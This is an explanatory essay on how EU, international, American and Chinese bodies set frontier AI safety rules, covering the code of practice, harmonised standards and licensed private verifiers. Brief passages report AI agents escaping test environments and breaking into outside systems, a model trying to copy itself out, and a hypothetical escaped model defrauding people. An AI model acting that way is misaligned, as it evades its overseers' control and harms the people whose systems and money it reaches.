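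The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each. Participants had until 30 March to send written feedback on the third draft, as the chairs explained in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties began to apply.

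The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory would have to address, but the third draft moved it to a list of further risks to consider. The final text requires signatories to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which ones they identify. The experts also consolidated the third draft's 16 safety commitments into ten.

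According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, the final code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specifically for models with systemic risk.

### Who approved it, and what happens without a code

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate on 1 August 2025. The Act originally also let the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act.

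The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed that option. This law, called the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and is better known for delaying the Act's duties on high-risk systems. Its reasoning is that codes have "limited legal effect" and so don't need formal approval. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

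Parliament has no vote at any stage of this process. It can veto a change to the computing threshold, a rough proxy for danger, but not the code, which describes how providers should decide whether a model is too dangerous. The usual defence, that there is nothing to veto because the code is voluntary, holds only to the extent that providers are free to ignore it.

Under Article 56, the Commission could also have written common rules itself, by implementing act, if the experts had failed to finish a code by August 2025 or the AI Office had found it inadequate. A committee of member-state representatives would have had to examine the draft first and could have blocked it. Unlike the code, these rules would have bound every provider.

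The Digital Omnibus kept the Commission's fallback power to write binding rules itself, but the Commission can't use it while an adequate code exists, even if a company refuses to sign. The Commission must keep evaluating the code, though, and on a natural reading it could later find the code inadequate and use the power then. The threat of binding rules written by officials gave providers a reason to cooperate with the drafters and help shape the code.

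### What signing changes

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter and Meta has refused, according to Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for developers' staff. (xAI signed only that chapter and not the other two.)

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission has promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports. It must also take commitments under a code into account when setting fines. But only a harmonised standard, not a code, creates a *presumption of conformity*, a legal rule that treats a provider as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 53* lets providers rely on a code until such a standard appears.

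A provider that doesn't sign the code must still meet the same legal duties. Under *Article 55*, it has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission suggests that the provider compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns that the provider may get more requests for information and access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works.

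Refusing therefore mostly means extra paperwork and scrutiny. A provider with a better method than the code's could accept that burden and make its case, but one that simply wanted weaker safeguards would have a harder time explaining each difference to the regulator.

### What the safety chapter specifies

The most important commitment requires each signatory to set criteria for how much risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must explain in its framework how it uses these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for error. It may develop, release or use the model only if the risk is acceptable by those criteria.

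Suppose one provider treats a model as too dangerous if it doubles beginners' success on a harmless laboratory task, and another only if it multiplies success by ten. Both tiers are measurable and could fit the code's wording. A model that tripled success would then be unacceptable only to the first provider. The AI Office could object that the second provider's tier wasn't "appropriate", but the code gives no number for deciding whether it was.

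The code is still stricter here than California's law, which requires a developer to describe its thresholds and mitigations. A signatory to the code also promises to stop if it does not meet the criteria it has set for itself. It must give the AI Office its framework and a report on each model justifying its decision.

The commitment on evaluations specifies the conditions of testing in more detail than the tests themselves. Signatories must test their models and also bring in qualified independent evaluators. According to Kodama and Chen, the commitment says evaluators should have enough staff, computing power and access, which may include access to a version of the model with few safeguards. The code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release, which is a useful protection against rushed outside evaluations.

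However, the provider chooses the evaluators, and much depends on how "adequate" is interpreted. A provider also doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The code defines this category, but the provider is the first to judge whether a model fits it. The code doesn't prescribe a particular biology test or a passing score.

Incident reporting is much more specific:

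| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If the incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Office can check most of this by looking at dates. The contrast with the other two commitments fits the advice of Schuett and colleagues, who thought reporting was ready for specific rules but evaluations were not.

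Under the security commitment, every signatory must protect its models against outside attackers who don't work for a state and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. Each provider decides which other attackers to plan for, considering what its models can do. The code doesn't require every provider to be able to stop a foreign intelligence service, which is the hardest case.

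### Complaints about the code

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the process favoured large AI companies. Model providers had their own workshops with the drafters, while most other participants had much less chance to speak. Article 56 itself gives providers a larger role. The AI Office may invite them to participate in drawing up codes, whereas civil society groups and academics "may support the process".

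The argument for giving providers extra influence is that they would have to carry out the measures and knew the most about whether the measures would work. Independent experts also controlled the text, and everyone could comment on the drafts. These are good reasons to consult providers about evaluation methods, but weaker reasons to give them extra influence over which harms matter. The drafters kept outside evaluations, which are expensive for companies and reduce their control. But they also made discrimination less prominent and let providers set risk levels. This outcome is compatible with capture, and also with experts honestly thinking that nobody yet knew what the right levels were.

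Companies made the opposite complaint. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". On outside evaluation, the code does add to what Parliament and the Council wrote. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't mention independent evaluators.

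The Commission answers that signing is voluntary. A code that only repeated Article 55 would also be useless, because the point was to add detail. But the guidelines make the code a benchmark even for companies that refused to sign, so it has some force over them too. It would be fairest for the AI Office to accept a different method whenever a provider can show that it works as well. Meta's complaint would be much stronger if the AI Office treated the lack of an outside evaluator as a breach in itself.

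### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

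The AI Office's first known step was to send formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks.

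The first set included questions about outside evaluations, so it is relevant to the dispute about overreach. The Commission hasn't named the recipients. If all of them had signed the code, the AI Office was only checking whether they were keeping a commitment, but if some hadn't, it was already using the code to decide what to ask signatories and non-signatories alike.

Pressure increased after AI agents escaped from test environments over the summer and broke into outside systems. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No fine or recall under these rules has become public.

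The AI Office is also trying to depend less on what companies tell it. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself. An implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex sets out how the Commission can demand access to a model and bring in independent experts. A regulator needs this access and expertise to challenge a provider's threshold. The Digital Omnibus says that the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent technical staff, but leaves funding to the normal budget process.

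People outside the AI Office have uneven access to it. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three new channels. Employees and contractors of model providers can report problems anonymously. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider. The public has a complaints tool, but it excludes the duties on general-purpose models. A university biologist who thought a provider's threshold was reckless couldn't use any of the three unless she also worked with the provider or built on its model.

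### Who fills the four parts in Europe

| Part of the requirement | Who fills it |
|---|---|
| Harm | Parliament and the Council define systemic risk broadly; the code names four risks that signatories must cover; providers identify others |
| Level that is too high | Each provider sets its own criteria and justifies them to the AI Office |
| Test | Providers choose the tests; the code sets conditions for signatories' evaluators; the AI Office can run its own evaluation |
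| Consequence | Signatories must not proceed if their own criteria make the risk unacceptable; providers choose the safeguards; the Commission can demand mitigation or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The Commission could still take over from providers the decision about how much risk is acceptable, without any change in the law. If the AI Office tested a model and concluded that its provider had tolerated too much biological risk, it could demand stronger safeguards under Article 55. To reach that conclusion, it would have to decide for itself how much risk was too much. Other providers would probably learn more about the acceptable level from the first such decision than from the code, even though neither Parliament nor the experts who wrote the code would have chosen that level.

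## Requirements written by standards bodies

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can rely on the code of practice only until a *harmonised standard* is published. A European standards body writes the standard at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity with the Act, which following the code doesn't provide.

The harmonised standards now being written cover the Act's *high-risk* systems. A system is high-risk because of its use, for instance in hiring, education or border control, or because it is a safety component of a product such as a lift. A frontier model isn't high-risk in itself, although a hiring tool that runs on one can be. No harmonised standard for frontier models exists yet, so there is no official European test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. But the high-risk standards are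 good evidence of how well harmonised standards might work for frontier models.

### How Europe makes a harmonised standard

The process has five steps, according to Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, a study by two political scientists at the University of Amsterdam:

1. The Commission drafts a request, after consulting the standards bodies, civil society groups and national experts. The AI request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
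2. CEN and CENELEC, two private non-profit organisations made up of national standards bodies, accept the request and pass it to a joint committee called JTC 21. More than 1,000 experts take part in the committee.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote on a draft in a stage called the enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text.
4. The Commission assesses whether the standard reflects the Act's requirements.
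5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a finished standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission accepts it, so the standard has no special legal effect before then.

EN 18286 was the first AI standard to complete all five steps. A formal vote to approve it closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' online catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October, almost three and a half years after the Commission's first request.

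EN 18286 describes a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to design, test and monitor its products. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, explains that a company that follows the standard is presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, which requires such a system. Following the standard doesn't show that any particular product is safe, because a company could follow every procedure and still set too low an accuracy target for a hiring tool.

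### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to a presentation on the Council of the European Union's website. The final text of the Act appeared only in July 2024, so for more than a year the experts were drafting standards for a bill that could still change. They missed the deadline, and in 2025 the Commission moved it to August 2026, when many of the high-risk duties were due to start. That would have left providers no time to adapt.

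The EU's Digital Omnibus then postponed the duties too, by 16 months for listed uses such as hiring (to 2 December 2027) and by 12 months for safety components (to 2 August 2028), according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. The European Parliament and Council cited the late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons.

Giving providers more time was reasonable, because they would otherwise have faced vague duties with no agreed way to meet them. But delays in private committees then partly determined when a public law took effect, and some experts on those committees work for companies that benefit from postponement. There is no good evidence that anyone stalled deliberately, and the size of the job could easily explain the delay. Still, a legislature that makes legal duties depend on a standard risks letting people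 with an interest in delay postpone those duties.

Article 41 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission write *common specifications* itself, by implementing act, when adequate standards are missing. It must first have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused, missed the deadline or produced something inadequate. There must also be no suitable standard in the *Official Journal* and none due within a reasonable time. A committee of member-state representatives votes on the Commission's draft. Following common specifications gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard, and a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is equivalent.

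The missed deadline arguably gave the Commission grounds to write common specifications itself under Article 41, but it proposed postponing the duties instead. One likely reason is that writing the specifications would have needed the same scarce expertise as writing the standards. Article 41 also covers general-purpose models, but the Commission would have to request a standard for them before it could write specifications.

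CEN and CENELEC also tried to speed up, announcing in October 2025 a small drafting group to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the enquiry went well (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). In that case, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the standard's next version. A standard could therefore gain legal effect before anyone fixed a serious flaw that a national body had spotted. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and say the enquiry remains open to everyone.

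JTC 21 now has 18 published standards and 35 in development, according to a fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Besides EN 18286, the main finished documents are a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists and technical reports on conformity assessment, data governance and environmental sustainability. Only EN 18286 appears to create a presumption of conformity so far. There are still no standards that settle how accurate or robust a high-risk system must be.

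### Do providers write the standard by default?

Companies have to keep designing their systems while they wait for standards. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues in Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that they therefore end up setting the standards themselves. Suppose a government agency uses AI to screen benefit claims for fraud, and no standard specifies an acceptable rate of false accusations. The agency or its supplier writes down how it handles errors. When the system wrongly accuses people, courts and regulators use that document to decide whether the agency complied. Without a standard to compare it to, they may treat the supplier's choices as the legal requirement.

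Cofone's main example of the danger is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. There was no published limit on errors that could have forced an earlier correction. The scandal is good evidence that missing standards let harm build up, but not that internal documents become the law. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021, and the data protection authority later fined the tax administration for discriminatory processing. General laws were enough to condemn the agency's conduct, whatever its own documents said.

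Cofone's American example is also mixed. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans hiring practices that cause unjustified disparities between groups, and federal agencies issued guidelines in 1978 for measuring these disparities. Under their *four-fifths rule*, one group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. If a test passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold. Cofone objects that the agencies wrote the guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests and never produced an equivalent for machine learning. This is a fair criticism of the guidance on proving that a test predicts job performance, but the four-fifths calculation works on any tool's results, so employers are not defining discrimination from scratch.

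Nobody can yet check Cofone's prediction for the AI Act's high-risk systems, because the duties for those systems don't apply yet. He also accepts that providers take a risk when they write their own definitions, since a court may reject those definitions.

Cofone's argument is most convincing when a regulator has no outside benchmark. He proposes asking whether a rule lets a regulator judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. The deadlines for reporting incidents in the EU's code of practice pass this test easily. The code's requirement that each frontier developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk mostly fails it, so the problem he describes may be worse for frontier models than for the systems he writes about.

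### International, American and Chinese standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. The committee has 51 participating countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and had 82 AI standards published or in development in November 2025, by Hennessy and Mügge's count. CEN and CENELEC can adopt these standards for Europe, with or without changes.

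Reusing international standards can save time, but they don't always fit the AI Act. Members of JTC 21 rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a basis for complying with the Act because it deals with operational risk, not the risks to people's health, safety and rights that the Act covers. The standard also applies to an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products.

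Frontier developers can still use the standard voluntarily. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an interview study by Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi, cites Anthropic as one adopter. A certificate shows that a company has a system for managing AI, but an auditor could issue one without judging whether the company's biological-weapon threshold is low enough.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It explains how organisations can identify, measure and manage risks, but explicitly does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it also published draft guidance on preventing their misuse.

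NIST's documents are binding only if a law or contract makes them so. California requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, but doesn't specify which ones they must use. NIST is experimenting with "zero drafts", early texts that it prepares with broad public input and offers to standards bodies. This could give people outside a standards committee a say before the committee settles its positions.

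In China the state has much more control over standards. *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), an explainer from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, describes the government's traditional role in standard-setting as heavy-handed, although the government's newer strategy gives industry more of a voice. The most important committee for AI safety is TC260, which is under the national standards administration and works closely with the internet regulator.

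TC260 published security requirements for generative AI services in 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document is far more exact than Europe's code. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It must test the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. The requirements are formally voluntary, but regulators rely on them when deciding whether a public service can launch.

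However, most of the 31 risks concern content, such as political material, discrimination and privacy violations. The 2024 document mentions biological weapons only as a longer-term concern. A 95% refusal rate would be a poor safeguard against them, because someone who is refused can rephrase the question and try again. TC260 shows that a committee can set numerical thresholds quickly when the state has already decided what it wants to prevent, but those thresholds would do little to prevent catastrophic risks.

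### Who sits in the committees

Standards bodies base their claim to authority partly on the wide range of people who can take part. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 AI standards experts, and one called AI standardization the most diverse standards process they had joined. But interviewees also said that civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries were underrepresented, mainly because participation takes so much time and money. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay specialists to work 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours.

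Each country has one vote at ISO and IEC, which should limit any single company's power, but a multinational can place experts in several national committees and influence all of their votes. Even without controlling any committee, it can have more influence than a group that can afford to send only one person to one committee.

OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies, by contrast, were largely absent, according to the interviewees. Older technology companies joined standards bodies because their products had to work together, as internet equipment does. A chatbot doesn't need a safety standard to function, so newer companies have less reason to learn the procedures. Frontier developers prefer faster forums, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes technical reports on safety. Without these developers, a committee writing frontier standards lacks their knowledge,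 but they may dominate it if they join in large numbers.

Roberts and Ziosi chose their interviewees to cover a variety of views and focused on fairness in language models, so the study can't measure how much influence each group has. Other evidence is mixed. Civil society groups have complained that large technology companies have captured JTC 21 and that its process is opaque, but in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the European consumer group ANEC reports that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

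The complaints have had some effect. The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency in the bodies that develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply.

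### How the Commission controls them

Hennessy and Mügge distinguish two ways a government can use private rule-writers. In *delegation*, the government grants a body authority and can take it back. In *orchestration*, the body already has authority, and the government can only enlist its help, for example with money or recognition. CEN and CENELEC are closer to delegation, because EU law gives them the right to write harmonised standards. ISO and IEC are closer to orchestration, because they could continue their work if the EU withdrew its recognition, though they would lose some prestige.

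The Commission can intervene in the work of the European standards bodies, but it has no comparable power over ISO and IEC. It can set the European bodies' tasks and deadlines, help to fund them, and refuse to publish a reference to their work. Under a 2022 law, only national standards bodies can make decisions on standards that the Commission requests. The Commission had complained that multinationals held too many votes in ETSI, a third European standards body, and it later gave ETSI only a secondary role in its request for AI standards.

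Once CEN and CENELEC accept a request, the Commission has no formal right to interfere with the content of the standards. But it has told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that it is involved in the AI work "much more than usual" and that several officials follow the discussions. It also assesses the AI standards itself, a job it normally leaves to independent consultants. Two members of JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had objected to drafts that conflicted with the Act.

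The evidence on what officials do inside the committee is thin. The study relies on ten off-the-record interviews. It calls the accelerated procedure of October 2025 unprecedented and suggests that it would come close to a public takeover of the process if the Commission had pressed for it, but doesn't establish that the Commission did. More Commission involvement makes the standards more likely to reflect what elected legislators wanted. But outsiders can't see who changed a draft or why, so it would be better if officials submitted their objections in writing and published them.

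### Who should decide what is acceptable

Critics of this route argue that standards bodies should not decide questions of rights and acceptable risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts AI with child booster seats, for which experts already understand the relevant measurements and tests. The Commission's request for AI standards covers questions such as whether a dataset is representative, which can be a mathematical, legal or moral question. The same is true of how much bias to allow in a hiring tool. An interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that following the American four-fifths rule would be illegal in the UK, so a committee can't treat it as a neutral formula.

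Outsiders also have trouble checking the committees' decisions. Drafts are usually confidential, and a finished standard can cost hundreds of pounds, even though the EU's highest court held in *James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org* that harmonised standards are part of EU law.

Defenders reply that a public mandate limits what the experts can decide. Parliament and the Council wrote the requirements, the Commission chose which subjects the standards cover and checks the finished standards, and member states or Parliament can object to a standard. The need for consensus among national bodies also makes it harder for one interest group to get its way. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the precedent of medicine, where standards involve difficult value judgments but work because regulators also approve drugs and courts can hold doctors responsible whether or not they followed a standard.

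This reply works better for tests than for the acceptable level of risk, which is partly a question of values. But if a committee refused to choose a level, each developer would have to choose its own, and Cofone's problem would return. The best solution is for legislators, or the Commission under their supervision, to state the acceptable level in the request and let the committee decide how to measure it.

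Standards bodies may also be too slow for frontier models, since ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop. If a committee had begun a three-year project when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it would have finished in March 2026 with a test designed for much weaker models. Roberts and Ziosi therefore recommend that standards bodies concentrate on established management practices and let AI safety institutes and industry groups write the detailed tests. This advice is sensible for procedures and tests, but it doesn't settle who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

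### Who fills the four parts

For frontier models outside China, standards are voluntary, so developers still choose the level, the test and the consequence unless another rule limits them.

| Part of the requirement | EU harmonised standards, for high-risk systems | ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, voluntary | TC260's requirements, for public generative AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Parliament and the Council name health, safety and fundamental rights | Each organisation identifies its own risks, with guidance | The committee lists 31 risks, following state policy |
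| Level that is too high | Providers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable; standards may narrow their choice | Each organisation | The committee sets minimum pass and refusal rates |
| Test | JTC 21, once its standards are ready; providers until then | Each organisation | The committee sets the number of questions and the sampling; providers write the questions |
| Consequence | The Act bars non-compliant systems from the market once the duties apply; national authorities enforce this | Each organisation decides; it may lose a certificate | Regulators can stop a service from launching |

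## Requirements written by licensed private verifiers

Standards bodies are slow partly because so many people have to agree. Some lawmakers would instead let private organisations write their own detailed safety rules under a government licence and check developers against them. California passed a voluntary version in September 2026, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would make the largest frontier developers hire a licensed verifier. Both texts call these verifiers independent verification organisations (IVOs).

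### Regulatory markets

The idea comes mainly from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they proposed that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. The government sets the outcome, and the private regulators work out how to achieve it. Companies can switch regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency.

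For instance, a government might set a maximum number of deaths per billion miles for self-driving cars. One private regulator could inspect the software, and another could monitor every car remotely. After a few years, the government could compare the accident records of the regulators' clients and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients did badly.

Comparing verifiers by their clients' safety records doesn't work well for catastrophes, because they are rare. Suppose the government wants each developer to have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a mass-casualty attack, but a careless verifier lets its client run a 1 in 100 chance. There is still about a 90% chance that the client causes no such attack in ten years, in which case the careless verifier would look as good as a careful one. The government would have to judge verifiers by their methods, which takes much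 of the expertise it was relying on them to provide.

Dean Ball adapts the idea to frontier AI in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which later sponsored California's bill. He proposes that a government commission license several private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards and audit its clients once a year. The commission could investigate these bodies and revoke their licences, but it would have no broad power to write rules.

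Ball wants several bodies so that they can experiment. One might specialise in models that anyone can download and modify, and another might use AI agents to monitor developers continuously.

### The safe harbour

Joining Ball's scheme would be voluntary. To attract developers, it would offer them a *safe harbour*, meaning protection from lawsuits for compensation when somebody misuses their models. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital couldn't sue the developer unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover a model that escaped from the developer's own test and defrauded people. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply.

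Ball compares AI developers to phone companies, which fraud victims can't sue just because the fraudster used a phone. He argues that a technology with many uses also has endless misuses, and no company could pay for the harm from all of them. He also worries that without a scheme of licensed private verifiers, judges and juries with no AI expertise would write the first safety standards.

A phone company can't screen every call, but a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, so the phone comparison is weaker than it seems. Liability gives the developer a reason to do this training well. The safe harbour removes much of that reason, so the public gains only if the verifier's standard is stricter than the precautions developers would take without the safe harbour.

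Ball accepts that legislators could choose weaker liability protection. For example, the protection could end when property damage exceeds $500 million, or courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless victims prove otherwise. A damage limit would suit catastrophic risk well because developers would remain liable for the worst harms.

### Ball's safeguard against a race to the bottom

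Developers who can choose their own regulator may choose the most lenient one. Ball would discourage this by making each client's safe harbour depend on its verifier keeping its licence. If a lax verifier certified Company B and B's model then caused a major harm, the commission could revoke the verifier's licence. Company A, another client, would then lose its safe harbour too, so A has a reason to avoid lax verifiers.

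The strength of that reason depends on how much A would lose if the verifier lost its licence. Suppose the lenient verifier saves A $50 million a year and has a 2% chance each year of losing its licence. A still gains on average unless losing the protection would cost it more than $2.5 billion. The cost could be that high if A could then be sued over models the verifier had already certified. But if A could sign up with another verifier and lose only a few months of protection, the threat would be weak.

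The commission might also hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence. If most of the industry had the same verifier, revocation would expose most of the industry at once. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to save it for serious misconduct.

### How an IVO would get a federal licence

The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for "very large" frontier developers, with no safe harbour in return. Fewer than ten companies would probably meet the revenue and spending thresholds.

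Under section 3(c), an organisation that wants a licence must submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan must include:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use;
- its procedure for prescribing corrective action and checking that the developer takes it;
- its way of keeping those methods up to date;
- any subcontractors;
- the technical qualifications of the people who would do the work.

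The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on the decision. The Under Secretary must also write minimum requirements for assessments, which could limit what applicants may propose.

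The verifier therefore drafts the detailed rules, and an official accepts or rejects them. One applicant might propose a laboratory trial with beginners and demand stronger safeguards for any model that doubled the beginners' success rate. Another might rely on interviews with biologists and object only to a tenfold improvement. The Under Secretary could approve both plans, and a developer could then hire whichever verifier it preferred.

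"Ensure" also sets a very high standard, since no known test can guarantee that a model is safe. The Under Secretary would have to interpret the word loosely to license any verifier.

### How much the benchmark leaves to the verifier

Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The benefits are at least as hard to estimate as the risk.

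Suppose a model would bring $40 billion in benefits a year but could also help someone kill 10,000 people. US transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the deaths alone would cost $130 billion. Three verifiers could set very different limits for this model.

| How the verifier weighs the model | Highest acceptable chance of the attack per year |
|---|---|
| Counts all $40 billion in benefits | About 31% |
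| Counts only the $2 billion that the model adds over its predecessor | About 1.5% |
| Counts $2 billion and gives mass deaths ten times the weight | About 0.15% |

Almost nobody would accept a 31% chance of 10,000 deaths, but all three calculations meet the bill's definition. The test also allows a profitable model to be more dangerous, because larger benefits can offset a larger risk.

The test also doesn't account for how cheaply a developer could reduce the risk further. If a model's benefits were 30 times its risk, the developer could pass without adding a $10 million safeguard that would halve the risk. British workplace safety law, by contrast, requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. An IVO could put a similar rule in its plan, but the bill doesn't require it to.

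The verifier would choose nearly every number in the formula that Congress sets. The Under Secretary could control those numbers by rejecting plans or setting strict minimum requirements.

### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

The bill provides for two kinds of outside check: a *compliance audit* of whether a developer followed its own framework, and an *adequacy assessment* of whether the framework and the developer's safety practices are good enough.

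| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need one | Large and very large | Very large only |
| Who does it | A competent third party, with no licence needed | A licensed IVO |
| What it covers | Whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework | Whether its framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations achieve the acceptable level |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |

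Suppose a developer's framework classifies a model as dangerous only if it multiplies beginners' success by ten, and a new model triples it. An auditor would correctly report that releasing the model complied with the framework. An independent verification organization should ask whether the threshold was too high.

Compliance audits need less judgment, so more firms can do them. They are the only kind of audit that Illinois lawmakers chose to require. However, a weak framework is the easiest to follow, and a developer that expects an audit has a reason to make vague promises.

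Under section 5, the IVO must send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes to the final report before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to explain in writing what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether it thinks that is enough. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

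If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to submit a supplemental report. It must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend work on the model. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether someone else can reproduce the findings.

Enforcement is weak when a developer declines to follow a recommendation. The fines in section 5, up to $1 million a day, apply to failures such as not hiring an IVO, withholding access or not filing reports. They don't clearly apply to a developer that meets those obligations but keeps its old safeguards. The Under Secretary's rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory, but a developer could argue that section 5 contains no fine for breaking those rules.

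### How an IVO could lose its licence

The bill lists six findings that would oblige the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change has compromised its independence from the AI industry;
- models it verified have failed to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation;
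- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed to meet its obligations under section 5.

An IVO can keep its licence after a model fails if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This protects honest verifiers when a client ignores their advice. It also encourages them to write long, defensive reports that list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

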